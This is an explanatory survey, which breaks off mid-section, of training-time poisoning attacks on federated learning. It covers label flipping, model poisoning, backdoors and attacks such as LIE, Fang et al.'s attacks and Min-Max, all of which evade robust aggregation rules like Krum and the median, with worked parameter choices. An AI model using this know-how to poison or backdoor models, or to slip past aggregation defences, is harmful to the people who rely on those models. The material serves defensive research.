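# Training-time attacks on federated learning by attackers with limited knowledge of the model

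## How federated learning works and how it can be poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model to a central server. The server combines the changes and sends out the updated model, and the process repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. What people type and photograph would be excellent training data for a keyboard or photo app, but it includes passwords and private messages.

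Federated learning soon reached consumer products. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey with many Google authors, reported that Google used it in its Gboard keyboard and on Pixel phones, and that Apple used it in iOS 13 for the QuickType keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri". *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) adds WeBank, a Chinese bank that used it to predict credit risk. These accounts are several years old, but they suggest that a corrupted model could give bad typing suggestions to a great many people at once or misjudge borrowers.

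In federated learning, the server builds its model from contributions that clients compute on their own data. It does not control the clients' machines and cannot inspect their data. A dishonest client can exploit this by poisoning the model, which means corrupting it through what goes into its training.

### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers called parameters. One small image classifier that McMahan and colleagues trained had about 1.7 million of them. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps until the model makes fewer errors on its training examples.

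A round begins when the server picks some of the available clients. A phone is typically available only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that its owner notices nothing. The server sends each selected client the current global model and a training program. The client then runs gradient descent on its own data. For each small batch of examples, it computes the direction in which each parameter should move to lower the error (the gradient) and takes a small step that way. When it has finished, it subtracts the model it received from the model it now has and sends the difference, called its update, to the server. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model. Avent and colleagues give 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days as typical for a model trained on phones.

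The rule for the last step is federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of selected clients, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total across the selected clients. Clients with more data get more weight.

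Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently at 2.0, and the server selects three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples. Local training changes the parameter to 2.4, 2.2 and 1.9 in their respective copies, so their updates are +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (−0.1) = 0.04, and the new global model is 2.04.

Federated averaging combines separately trained neural networks by averaging their parameters, and it depends on the networks starting from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, and the result was much worse than either network. When the two networks started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the average was better than both. To give clients this common start, the standard scheme sends the whole model to every selected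 client, including any dishonest one.

The formula needs only a sum, so secure aggregation can hide the individual updates from the server. Hiding them matters because, for some simple text models, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed, as McMahan and colleagues note. *DisAgg* (2026) credits Bonawitz and colleagues (2017) with the first practical protocol. In it, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask, which one client adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. If the contributions are 0.4 and 0.2 and the mask is 7.3, the server receives 7.7 and −7.1. The server learns nothing from either number alone, but they add up to 0.6, the correct total. With more clients, each one applies a mask for every other client, and all the masks cancel in the sum (*OLYMPIA*, 2023). If a client drops out mid-round, the remaining clients supply pieces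 of its secrets so that the server can remove its leftover masks. Because the updates are hidden, the server can no longer screen them one at a time, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020).

### Phones and organisations

Federated learning can be cross-device or cross-silo, and the difference matters to an attacker. In cross-device learning, the clients are devices such as phones. Avent and colleagues put the population at between a million and ten billion devices, of which the server selects 50 to 5,000 for each round. Typically, at least 5% of those selected fail or drop out. A given phone probably takes part in training a model at most once. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, say there are usually no more than 100 clients,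 and most of them take part in every round.

If 1,000 of ten million phones are selected in each of 5,000 rounds, an attacker's single phone will be selected 0.5 times on average. An attacker with 10,000 phones, a malicious share of 0.1%, will have an average of one selected per round, though some rounds will include two or three and many will include none. If twenty hospitals all take part in every round and one is dishonest, the malicious share is 5%, and the attacker can watch how the model responds throughout training and adjust.

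### Why honest updates disagree

Data on real devices are not independent and identically distributed (non-IID), because each dataset reflects one user's habits. If every client instead held a random sample of the same pool of data, honest updates would be similar, and a server could treat an unusual one as suspect. Avent and colleagues list several ways clients can differ. People write the same word with different slants, and kangaroos appear almost only in photographs from Australia. Two users can label the same sentence differently because they disagree about its tone, and some users have far more data than others.

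McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case of skewed data. They sorted a standard set of handwritten digits from zero to nine, cut it into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so that most clients saw only two digits. A client with only threes and sevens pushes the model to tell those two apart, even if it gets worse at the other eight. With one pass over the local data per round, in batches of ten, the model needed 350 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 34 when the same data were shuffled before the split. But skewed data do not always slow training. On a text task built from Shakespeare's plays, training took fewer rounds when each client held the lines of one speaking role than when the lines were shuffled across clients. The researchers suspected this was because a few roles had many lines.

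An unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists this ambiguity among the reasons why non-IID data make poisoning easier. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) raises the ethical concern that in tasks such as content moderation, where honest people disagree, a server that discards outliers may also discard the views of minorities.

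### Data poisoning and model poisoning

An attacker who controls a client can interfere at two points. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training data and then lets the training program run normally. The simplest version is label flipping, such as marking every picture of a three as an eight. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the client's update before it is submitted. Theoretical papers often call a client that does this Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything.

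Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because a model-poisoning client could compute and submit any update that results from training on corrupted data. But training on corrupted data cannot always produce the update an attacker wants. For example, the first of the three clients above, with 100 examples and a tenth of the weight, might want to move the parameter from 2 to 5.0. It could guess that the other two updates will roughly cancel, as they do here, and submit +30. The average update would then be 0.1 × 30 + 0.06 − 0.06 = 3.0, which moves the global parameter to 5.0. To get the same result by data poisoning, the client would need 100 examples that make ordinary training move the parameter from 2 to 32 in a single round. Such examples may not exist, depending on the model and the training program.

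### Untargeted attacks, backdoors and how to measure them

An untargeted attack lowers the global model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour alone and adds a hidden response to a trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish artificial triggers, such as a letter "F" that the attacker stamps onto an image, from semantic ones, which are properties that some inputs already have, such as stripes in the background behind a car. (There are also targeted attacks without any trigger, which aim to get a few particular inputs wrong.)

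Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are more serious. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) calls targeted attacks much weaker because they affect only some inputs. That seems right if harm means total errors, but an operator can at least measure the drop in accuracy from an untargeted attack. Avent and colleagues warn that accuracy on the training data may not reveal a backdoor, and that defences against untargeted attacks often fail against targeted ones for much the same reason.

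The two aims need different measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. The attack impact is the drop in accuracy caused by the attack, in percentage points, so a fall from 85% to 60% is an impact of 25. For a backdoor, the main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs, excluding those already in the target class, that get the attacker's chosen output. If a test set has 1,000 images of each of ten classes and the attacker wants every image with the trigger to be labeled "bird", the tester adds the trigger only to the 9,000 images that do not show birds, because an unpoisoned model would label the real birds "bird" anyway. If the model labels 8,100 of those 9,000 images "bird", the ASR is 90%.

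Attack success rate (ASR) means little without clean accuracy. A model that labels every input "bird" has an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%, and no operator would deploy it. The benchmark study *SoK* (2025) therefore requires an effective backdoor to score high on both.

### How much weaker is data poisoning?

Shejwalkar and colleagues ran strengthened versions of both kinds of untargeted attack against plain federated averaging, on datasets of handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and shopping records (Purchase). The data-poisoning attacker had ten times as many clients as the other attacker.

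| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Under data poisoning, 0.1% of clients malicious | Under model poisoning, 0.01% of clients malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% (impact 2.0) | 73.4% (impact 10.0) |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% (impact 1.5) | 82.9% (impact 3.7) |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% (impact 0.1) | 76.4% (impact 9.0) |

One explanation, which *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) reports for label flipping, is that the corrupted update is of ordinary size, so averaging it with many honest updates removes most of its effect. A model-poisoning client can compensate by scaling up its update.

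Experiments alone can't show whether data poisoning is inherently weaker than sending arbitrary updates or whether nobody has yet found the best poisoned data. Avent and colleagues conjectured the former in 2019 but knew of no proof. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) proved it for a particular setting, and a small instance of the paper's construction illustrates the idea. There are three clients, one of them malicious, and a model with one parameter. The honest gradients are +1 and −1, and the loss function (the measure of error that training lowers) prevents any data from producing a gradient outside that range. As a defense, the server averages only the two values closest together. A malicious client that can send any number sends 2. This is closer to +1 than −1 is, so the server averages 1 and 2 and gets 1.5, whereas the honest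 average is 0. A client that can only choose its data can send at most 1, in which case the server gets 1.

The larger advantage in the proof comes from reacting during training. The malicious client watches the messages and switches to sending an extremely large number if a single honest training example changes. The server discards that number and goes back to the honest average. Changing one example therefore changes the final model a great deal, and a training method this sensitive has weaker guarantees on new data. With $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, Boudou and colleagues show that the added sensitivity grows in proportion to $f/(n-f)$ under data poisoning and at least as fast as $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ under arbitrary updates.

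The theorem shows a real gap, but only under narrow conditions. The lower bound covers convex losses (error surfaces with a single valley, unlike those of neural networks), one aggregation rule, a malicious share of at least a third of clients, and an attacker who sees every message. It also assumes that a data-poisoning client fixes its dataset before training starts. Avent and colleagues note that a client who takes part repeatedly could change its data between rounds, so some of the gap may come from how data poisoning is defined.

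Other results, however, show that poisoned data can sometimes do what malicious gradients do. Farhadkhani and colleagues studied personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own variant of the model alongside the global one. They proved that if a converging sequence of malicious gradients can steer the global model to a chosen target, then some dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The attacker works out which local model it would have to report, then labels enough examples with that model for honest training to reproduce it. The proof again assumes convex losses, and also that the system reliably learns what a user with plenty of data wants. For neural networks, *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2024) starts from a malicious gradient and searches for data points that would produce it. In a worst-case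 scenario, poisoning as little as 1% of the training points reduced a network to random guessing.

Some updates cannot come from any dataset, but an attacker does not always need them. Data poisoning is also easier, because the attacker only has to feed a client false data and can leave its software alone. Avent and colleagues expected that many more clients could be in a position to do this than to tamper with updates, so the tenfold difference in the table is reasonable. Even with that difference, model poisoning did more damage on all three datasets.

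## What an attacker knows about the model and the server

Security researchers usually classify attackers as white-box, gray-box or black-box by how much they know about the model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture (what layers it has and how they connect), its parameter values and its training data. A black-box attacker knows none of these and can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. A gray-box attacker knows some of them, such as the architecture or part of the data, but not others, such as the exact parameters.

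These categories suit a model that a company trains privately and then sells access to, but they fit federated learning badly. Every selected client receives the whole model and, in the arrangement that *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) describes, has agreed to its architecture. An attacker who controls a selected client therefore has white-box access to the model, but cannot see the other clients' data or updates and may not know the server's aggregation rule.

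### Conflicting uses of the same words

Researchers have adapted the older terms for attacker knowledge to federated learning in different ways. *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (2023) calls an attacker white-box if it sees the other clients' gradients. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" for a server that hides its aggregation rule. The attacker with "no knowledge" in *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2021) has the global model and everything on the clients it controls, and lacks only the aggregation rule.

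"Full knowledge" also has no consistent definition. Wei and colleagues include knowledge of the aggregation rule, but *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) does not. "Partial knowledge" usually means that the attacker sees only its own clients' data and updates, but *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) uses it for an attacker who knows the number of honest clients but cannot see what they submit.

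Two gray-box attackers can have opposite kinds of knowledge. In Liu and Ditzler's *PACOL* (2023), the gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a pre-trained model but not the data for its later fine-tuning. A federated client is more like the second attacker, because it has the parameters but not other people's data.

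### Six separate questions

An attacker's knowledge is easier to describe one kind at a time. An attacker that knows the model's architecture and parameters can compute how a given example or update would change the model. If it sees the other clients' updates, it can tell how far its own can differ from them without standing out. If it knows the aggregation rule, it can work out what would happen to an update that does stand out. It can use its own data to compute an honest update for comparison. Control over labels also matters, because some attackers can change an input but not its label. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign does not decide how a car company labels a photograph of it.

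| Attacker | Architecture | Parameters | Own data | Others' updates | Aggregation rule | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can only alter a client's data | Only if public | No | The data it can alter | No | Only if public | Sometimes |
| A compromised client | Yes | Yes, when selected | Yes | At most their combined effect | Only if public | Its own |
| A fake client | Yes | Yes, when selected | None, unless it finds some elsewhere | At most their combined effect | Only if public | Only for data it finds |
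| A colluding group | Yes | Yes, when any member is selected | All members' data | Members' updates, and at most the combined effect of the rest | Only if public | Its members' |
| A party holding one part of the model | Its own part | Its own part | Yes | Depends on the system | Only if public | Often none |

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues say that malicious participants in federated learning can inject poisoned data without direct access to the global model. That describes the attacker in the first row, but not the clients in the next three rows, who are all gray-box attackers in the broad sense that they see only some of what they would like to see.

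### Surrogate models

An attacker who cannot see the parameters can train a surrogate, a stand-in for the real model. *PACOL* shows how this works, though in continual learning, where one model learns a series of tasks in turn. Liu and Ditzler wanted the model to forget its first task. Adding mislabeled examples from that task to the later training data would do this, but a filter could find many of them. Instead, they slightly altered correctly labeled examples from later tasks to make the gradient resemble the one that the mislabeled examples would have produced.

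The attacker needs a model to compute these gradients. The white-box attacker used the real parameters. The gray-box attacker knew only the architecture and trained a surrogate on separate data from the first task. The black-box attacker also trained a surrogate, but without knowing the architecture. The victim was a continual learner that rehearses old tasks on generated imitations of their data. The table gives accuracy on the first task when 5% of the samples in the poisoned later tasks were malicious.

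| Dataset | No attack | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 93.3% | 83.4% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
| Digits, two at a time | 87.1% | 65.7% | 66.7% | 63.7% |
| House numbers, two digits at a time | 71.0% | 59.8% | 61.8% | 58.8% |

On rotated digits, the attack did less damage as the attacker knew less. On the other two datasets, the differences were within the reported margins of error. Not knowing the parameters therefore weakened the attack only slightly. But even the black-box attacker had real data from the task it wanted the model to forget, which someone tampering with a stranger's phone might not have.

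### Estimating the other clients' updates

A federated client rarely needs a surrogate for the model, but it does need a substitute for the other clients' updates, and it can get a rough one from past global models. As *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) explains, subtracting one global model from the next gives the sum of the updates that the server applied. In the earlier example with three clients, the global parameter moved from 2.0 to 2.04. The first client had submitted +0.4 with a weight of 0.1, which accounts for the whole 0.04. That client can conclude that the other two canceled each other out, but not that their updates were +0.2 and −0.1. The calculation requires plain averaging, a known weight and two consecutive global models, which a phone that takes part only once will not have.

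An attacker can also train honestly on its own data and use the results to estimate what honest clients would send. *Cronus* (2019) gives its attacker data from the same distribution as the honest clients' data for this purpose. A colluding group has a larger sample than a single client. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) measured how accurate such estimates are. In its attack, malicious clients push the global model opposite to the direction it would otherwise move, so the attacker must guess whether each parameter is about to rise or fall. The attacker guessed correctly for an average of 72% of the parameters with ten malicious clients out of 50, and 76% with 20 out of 100, compared with about half for random guessing.

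Knowing more about the other clients helps an attacker more under some aggregation rules than others. Fang and colleagues attacked a simple digit classifier trained by 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They tested Krum, which selects the submitted model closest to its neighbours, and trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. When the attacker went from seeing only its own clients to seeing every client's data and models, the attack impact rose from 58 to 66 points against Krum and from 11 to 40 points against trimmed mean.

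An attacker can make up for limited knowledge by controlling more clients. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023) applied the same attack to federated training of a search-ranking model that used Krum. Full knowledge gave a clear advantage when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious, but the advantage shrank at 30% and 40% because the attacker could learn most of what it needed from the honest updates its own clients computed.

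### Using an attack designed for a different rule

An attacker that does not know the aggregation rule can assume one, design an attack for it and hope that it transfers to the real one. Fang and colleagues tested this on the same digit classifier, with an attacker who saw only its own clients. They also included the median, which takes the middle value of each parameter. The table gives the attack impact in percentage points.

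| Attack designed for | Server uses Krum | Server uses trimmed mean | Server uses median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 56 | 3 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 13 | 7 |

The Krum attack raised the error rate by 56 percentage points against Krum, but by only 3 points against trimmed mean and 5 against median. Fang and colleagues describe it as transferring well to the other two rules because the relative increases were 25% and 38%, but those are increases on small error rates. The transfer from trimmed mean to median is not very surprising, since Fang and colleagues use the same attack for both rules.

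### Does keeping the rule secret protect training?

If attacks lose force when they meet an unexpected rule, an operator might hope to protect training by hiding its rule. Zhao, Xie and colleagues develop this argument in detail. It can be set out as follows:

1. The operator can keep its aggregation rule secret.
2. An attack designed without knowledge of the rule does much less damage than one designed for it.
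3. The attacker cannot make up the difference by watching the training.
4. Therefore, keeping the rule secret protects the model.

The server can easily keep its aggregation rule secret, because only the server runs it, but the secrecy may be hard to justify to participants. Fang and colleagues point out that a provider may publish its rule so that people trust the system, and twenty hospitals training a model together might well insist on knowing how the server treats their updates. The server may also need to keep more than the rule secret. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (2021) proposes a series of checks on clients, one of which uses a validation set. An attacker who obtains that set can train on it and pass the check.

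The evidence for the second premise is mixed. It holds for Krum in the table above, where an attacker who wrongly assumed trimmed mean did no damage. But an attacker who made the same mistake about a server using the median did as much damage as one who knew the rule, because the same attack is used against both. Some attacks don't require knowledge of the server's aggregation rule. *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* lists three (LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum), and *XFED* (2026) claims that an attack succeeds without knowledge of the rule or of any other client's data or updates.

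The third premise is the weakest. Zhao, Xie and colleagues concede that attackers could try several attacks against a fixed rule and keep the one that works best. Wei and colleagues built an attack that adjusts itself without knowing the rule. In each round, it measures the distance between the new global model and the malicious model it last submitted. If the two are close, the server has probably accepted the submission, so the attacker makes the attack stronger. Otherwise, the attacker makes it weaker. They report that this attack produced the attacker's chosen output up to 76% of the time, compared with about 90% for an attack they designed knowing the rule. The distance test suits Krum, which adopts one client's entire model. It should be less informative under a rule that averages many models, since the result need not be close to any one of them.

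McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, use a subtler signal to plant a backdoor. The malicious client trains six small reference models on its own data, three of them poisoned to different degrees and three clean. It then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs on images with the trigger. Applied to the latest global model, the classifier gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the backdoor got in. The client averages the recent scores and uses the result to set its next training objective:

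$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}} + (1-\bar v)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}}$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average score, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}$ is the error on the backdoor task, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}}$ measures how far the client's model has moved from the previous global model. The client stays closer to the global model when the backdoor seems to be failing (low $\bar v$) and concentrates on the backdoor when it seems to be working.

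On CIFAR10, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) against Krum from 3% for ordinary data poisoning to 100%. Against the median, the ASR rose only from 18% to 29%, and on a dataset of clothing images it fell from 24% to 20%. McGaughey and colleagues explain that the median is computed separately for each parameter, which makes it harder for the client to detect its own influence.

These figures slightly overstate the attack's success. McGaughey and colleagues tried three measures of distance and reported the best one for each defence, but an attacker who doesn't know the defence couldn't choose that way. With cosine similarity, the ASR against Krum was only 2%. Huber loss, however, beat ordinary poisoning against eight of the nine defences on CIFAR10, so a single fixed choice would usually have worked. A larger limitation is that the experiments used ten clients with similar data, all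 taking part in every round. This resembles a small group of organisations more than a network of phones, where a phone selected only once would get no feedback on what it submitted.

### Choosing the rule at random

To stop attackers from discovering a fixed rule, Zhao, Xie and colleagues propose that the server pick one at random in each round from a secret list. This is a form of what *Federated and Transfer Learning* (2022) calls moving target defence, in which a system keeps changing so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose that $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the harm that attack $i$ does to rule $j$. An attacker who knows the list and the probabilities can choose the attack with the greatest average harm. One who doesn't must choose in some other way, and can do no better:

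$$\mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_j[\alpha_{i,j}] \le \max_i \mathbb{E}_j[\alpha_{i,j}]$$

The inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. It does not guarantee protection, since an attacker may happen to pick the best attack and do the maximum harm.

Random choice also needs enough good rules on the list. Zhao, Xie and colleagues prove that it withstands an attack if the probability of picking a rule that resists the attack is greater than $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the most that a defeated rule moves the model against the honest direction and $b$ is the least that a resistant rule moves it in that direction. If a defeated rule can undo three steps of progress and a resistant one makes at least one step, the proof requires the server to pick resistant rules more than 75% of the time. They report that random selection made training significantly more robust in experiments. In one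 version, the server uses root data (a small clean dataset of its own) to favor rules whose results look right, so some of that version's protection comes from the root data rather than from secrecy.

The transfer results of Fang and colleagues show how choosing secretly from a list that includes a weak rule can be worse than announcing a stronger one. Suppose an operator secretly tosses a coin before training to choose between Krum and trimmed mean. If the attacker uses the Krum attack, the expected impact is 29.5 points, the average of 56 against Krum and 3 against trimmed mean. If it uses the trimmed-mean attack, the expected impact is 6.5, and if it also tosses a coin, 18. If the operator had announced that it was using trimmed mean, the stronger of these two attacks would have had an impact of 13. The secret coin toss is therefore better only if the attacker is likely to choose the trimmed-mean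 attack, and an attacker who suspects that Krum is on the list has good reason to avoid that attack.

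## Robust averaging and the attacks that defeat it without seeing other clients' updates

Plain averaging lets a single malicious client change the result by any amount. Suppose five clients submit updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 100 for the same parameter, and the last client is malicious. The four honest updates average 1.05, but all five average 20.84, and a larger malicious update would raise the average further. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a calculation whose result a few extreme values cannot move very far.

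### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The median and trimmed mean are coordinate-wise rules, meaning they treat each parameter separately. In this example, the median is 1.1. (With an even number of clients, the server averages the middle two values.) For the trimmed mean, the server drops the $\beta$ smallest and $\beta$ largest values and averages the rest. With $\beta = 1$, it drops 0.9 and 100, and the remaining three values average 1.1.

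Krum compares whole updates instead. If at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the server finds the $n-f-2$ updates closest to each update $\Delta_i$, calls this set $N_i$, and adds up the squared distances:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Krum then adopts only the update with the lowest score. In the example, each update has two neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, so Krum adopts one of them. The updates 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05, and the malicious update scores about 19,500. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

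Krum is weak in large models because it compares updates by distance, and a distance calculated over a million parameters barely changes when one parameter is badly wrong. An attacker can therefore hide a large error in a single parameter. Bulyan, a later rule, addresses this by using Krum repeatedly to choose a set of updates and then taking a kind of trimmed mean of them.

All of these rules come with mathematical guarantees, whose conditions Fang and colleagues set out. Krum converges for certain loss functions if $f < (n-2)/2$, which allows up to 48 malicious clients out of 100. Bulyan needs $f \le (n-3)/4$, or at most 24 out of 100. The trimmed mean needs $f \le \beta < n/2$ and a strongly convex loss, one whose single valley curves upward everywhere. If each client has $k$ training examples, the final error is then of the order

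$$\frac{f}{n\sqrt{k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. No rule can achieve a better rate, and the median matches it for strongly convex losses.

An attack can ruin a model without violating these guarantees. They assume strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. The first term also depends on the malicious share $f/n$, so if an attacker keeps 20% of the clients as the system grows, recruiting more clients does not reduce it. The formula also describes only how fast the error shrinks, not how large it is. Fang and colleagues point out that an error of $1/\sqrt{k}$ and one a hundred times larger count as the same rate.

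Robust rules also reduce accuracy somewhat when nobody is attacking, because they discard information from honest clients. When Fang and colleagues trained a small neural network on handwritten digits, its error rate was 4% with plain averaging, 6% with the median or trimmed mean, and 11% with Krum. On microscope images of tissue from patients with bowel cancer, the error rate was 9% with averaging, 17% with the median or trimmed mean, and 29% with Krum.

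### What robust rules let through

In the example with five clients, the trimmed mean was 1.1, while the honest average was 1.05. The server discarded the malicious 100, but it also had to discard the lowest honest value, 0.9, which raised the result. Submitting a million instead of 100 would have had the same effect. The trimmed mean thus limits the attacker's influence on one parameter in one round but does not eliminate it.

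Fang and colleagues show that the most harmful attack on the trimmed mean is to submit values that all lie beyond the honest ones, on whichever side the attacker prefers. If honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, 20% of clients are malicious, and the server trims as many values from each end as there are malicious clients, this attack moves the trimmed mean by about $0.42\sigma$ and the median by about $0.3\sigma$.

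Shifts of this size can do a lot of damage if they recur in every round. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) measured this damage in *A Little Is Enough* by shifting every parameter that every participant submitted. Their 51 machines each held a random piece of the same dataset, which makes defense easier than in federated learning, where clients' data differ.

| Shift in every parameter | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on CIFAR10 |
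|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| $1\sigma$ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| $1.5\sigma$ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

On CIFAR10, a shift of half a standard deviation was enough to cut accuracy by more than half. Baruch and colleagues think accuracy on the digits held up better because the task is easy and the participants soon agree on what to learn, which makes $\sigma$ small. An attacker can shift updates further on harder tasks, where honest participants disagree more. Skewed data have a similar effect. Fang and colleagues found that error rates under their attacks on the median and trimmed mean rose as clients' data differed more, though they also rose without an attack.

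To exploit this room without being conspicuous, an attacker has to estimate how much honest updates vary.

### Estimates from compromised clients

Baruch and colleagues' attack, usually called LIE after the paper's title, uses the attacker's own clients as a sample. Each compromised client first trains honestly. The attacker pools the results and calculates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$. Every compromised client then submits the same value, $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$, where $z$ is small enough that some honest clients' values are further from the mean.

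Suppose the attacker controls 24 of 50 clients. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients whose values lie above its own. Two out of 50 is 4%, and 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attacker sets $z$ to 1.75. If two honest values lie above the malicious one and the other 24 lie below it, the malicious value is the median. This calculation is a little optimistic, since only 26 of the clients are honest and 4% of 26 is about one. The version in *SoK* counts only honest clients, which gives a $z$ of about 1.43.

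The same updates can also defeat Krum. If honest updates vary independently around their average in each of $d$ parameters, with standard deviation $\sigma$, two of them are typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. A malicious update that is $1\sigma$ from the average in every parameter is about as far from a typical honest update. The malicious updates are identical to each other, so the distances between them are zero, which gives them lower scores than honest updates.

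With 20% of clients malicious and a shift of $1\sigma$, LIE reduced accuracy on CIFAR10 by about 39 points against Krum, 31 against Bulyan and 27 against the trimmed mean. It cost plain averaging only about 17 points, because averaging dilutes the shift to $0.2\sigma$, whereas Krum adopts a malicious update whole. But a single client could defeat averaging by submitting a huge number, so averaging is not the safer choice. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule could assign one malicious client to do this and use the rest for LIE.

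With ten malicious clients out of 51, the formula for $z$ allows a shift of only about $0.5\sigma$, half the shift that Baruch and colleagues used in these experiments. The tested rules therefore tolerated larger shifts than the formula predicts, but the results are weaker evidence of how much harm an attacker would do by following the formula.

LIE can also plant a backdoor. The attacker trains a model to respond to the trigger, then clips each parameter to within $z\sigma_j$ of the mean. With 24% of clients malicious and a $z$ of only 0.2, CIFAR10 models trained with the three robust rules gave the attacker's chosen label to 81% to 95% of images with the trigger, compared with 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by four to eight percentage points under the robust rules.

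Fang and colleagues' attack on the median and trimmed mean uses similar estimates but deliberately submits values outside the honest range. The attacker averages its own clients' honest models to guess which way each parameter will move. If it expects a fall, it submits values between $\mu_j + 3\sigma_j$ and $\mu_j + 4\sigma_j$. For example, suppose a parameter is at 1.2 and honest training on the compromised clients moves it to 1.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker would submit values between 1.35 and 1.45. With 80 honest clients and a normal distribution, a value of $\mu_j + 3\sigma_j$ exceeds all the honest ones about 90% of the time. Far larger values would have the same effect but be easier to notice.

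Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum aims to make the server select a malicious model. The attacker creates this model by moving the current global model by an amount $\lambda$ against the expected direction of training. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and halves it until Krum, run on the attacker's own computer, selects the malicious model over the models that the compromised clients trained honestly. The other compromised clients submit near-copies of the malicious model, which give it close neighbours and therefore a low score.

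The table shows the attack impact in percentage points when the attacker saw only its own 20 clients out of 100 and knew the rule.

| Data, with a neural network | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 8 | 22 |
| Tissue images | 44 | 52 | 40 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 14 | 12 | 14 |

In these tests, random noise with the same spread as honest models never had an impact above eight points, so the harm comes from pushing in a consistent direction. The operator also had little warning, because training error kept falling during the attack. Fang and colleagues tried keeping the best global model from any round instead of the last one. On the digits, this cut the impact against the median from 22 points to five, but the impact against Krum was still 59 points.

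### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Fang and colleagues' attack is designed for a particular rule. Min-Max and Min-Sum, which *XFED* credits to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), aim instead to satisfy any server that judges updates by their distance from each other. The attacker starts with the average $\bar\Delta$ of the honest updates it can compute and moves it in a harmful direction $p$:

$$\Delta^{m} = \bar\Delta + \gamma p$$

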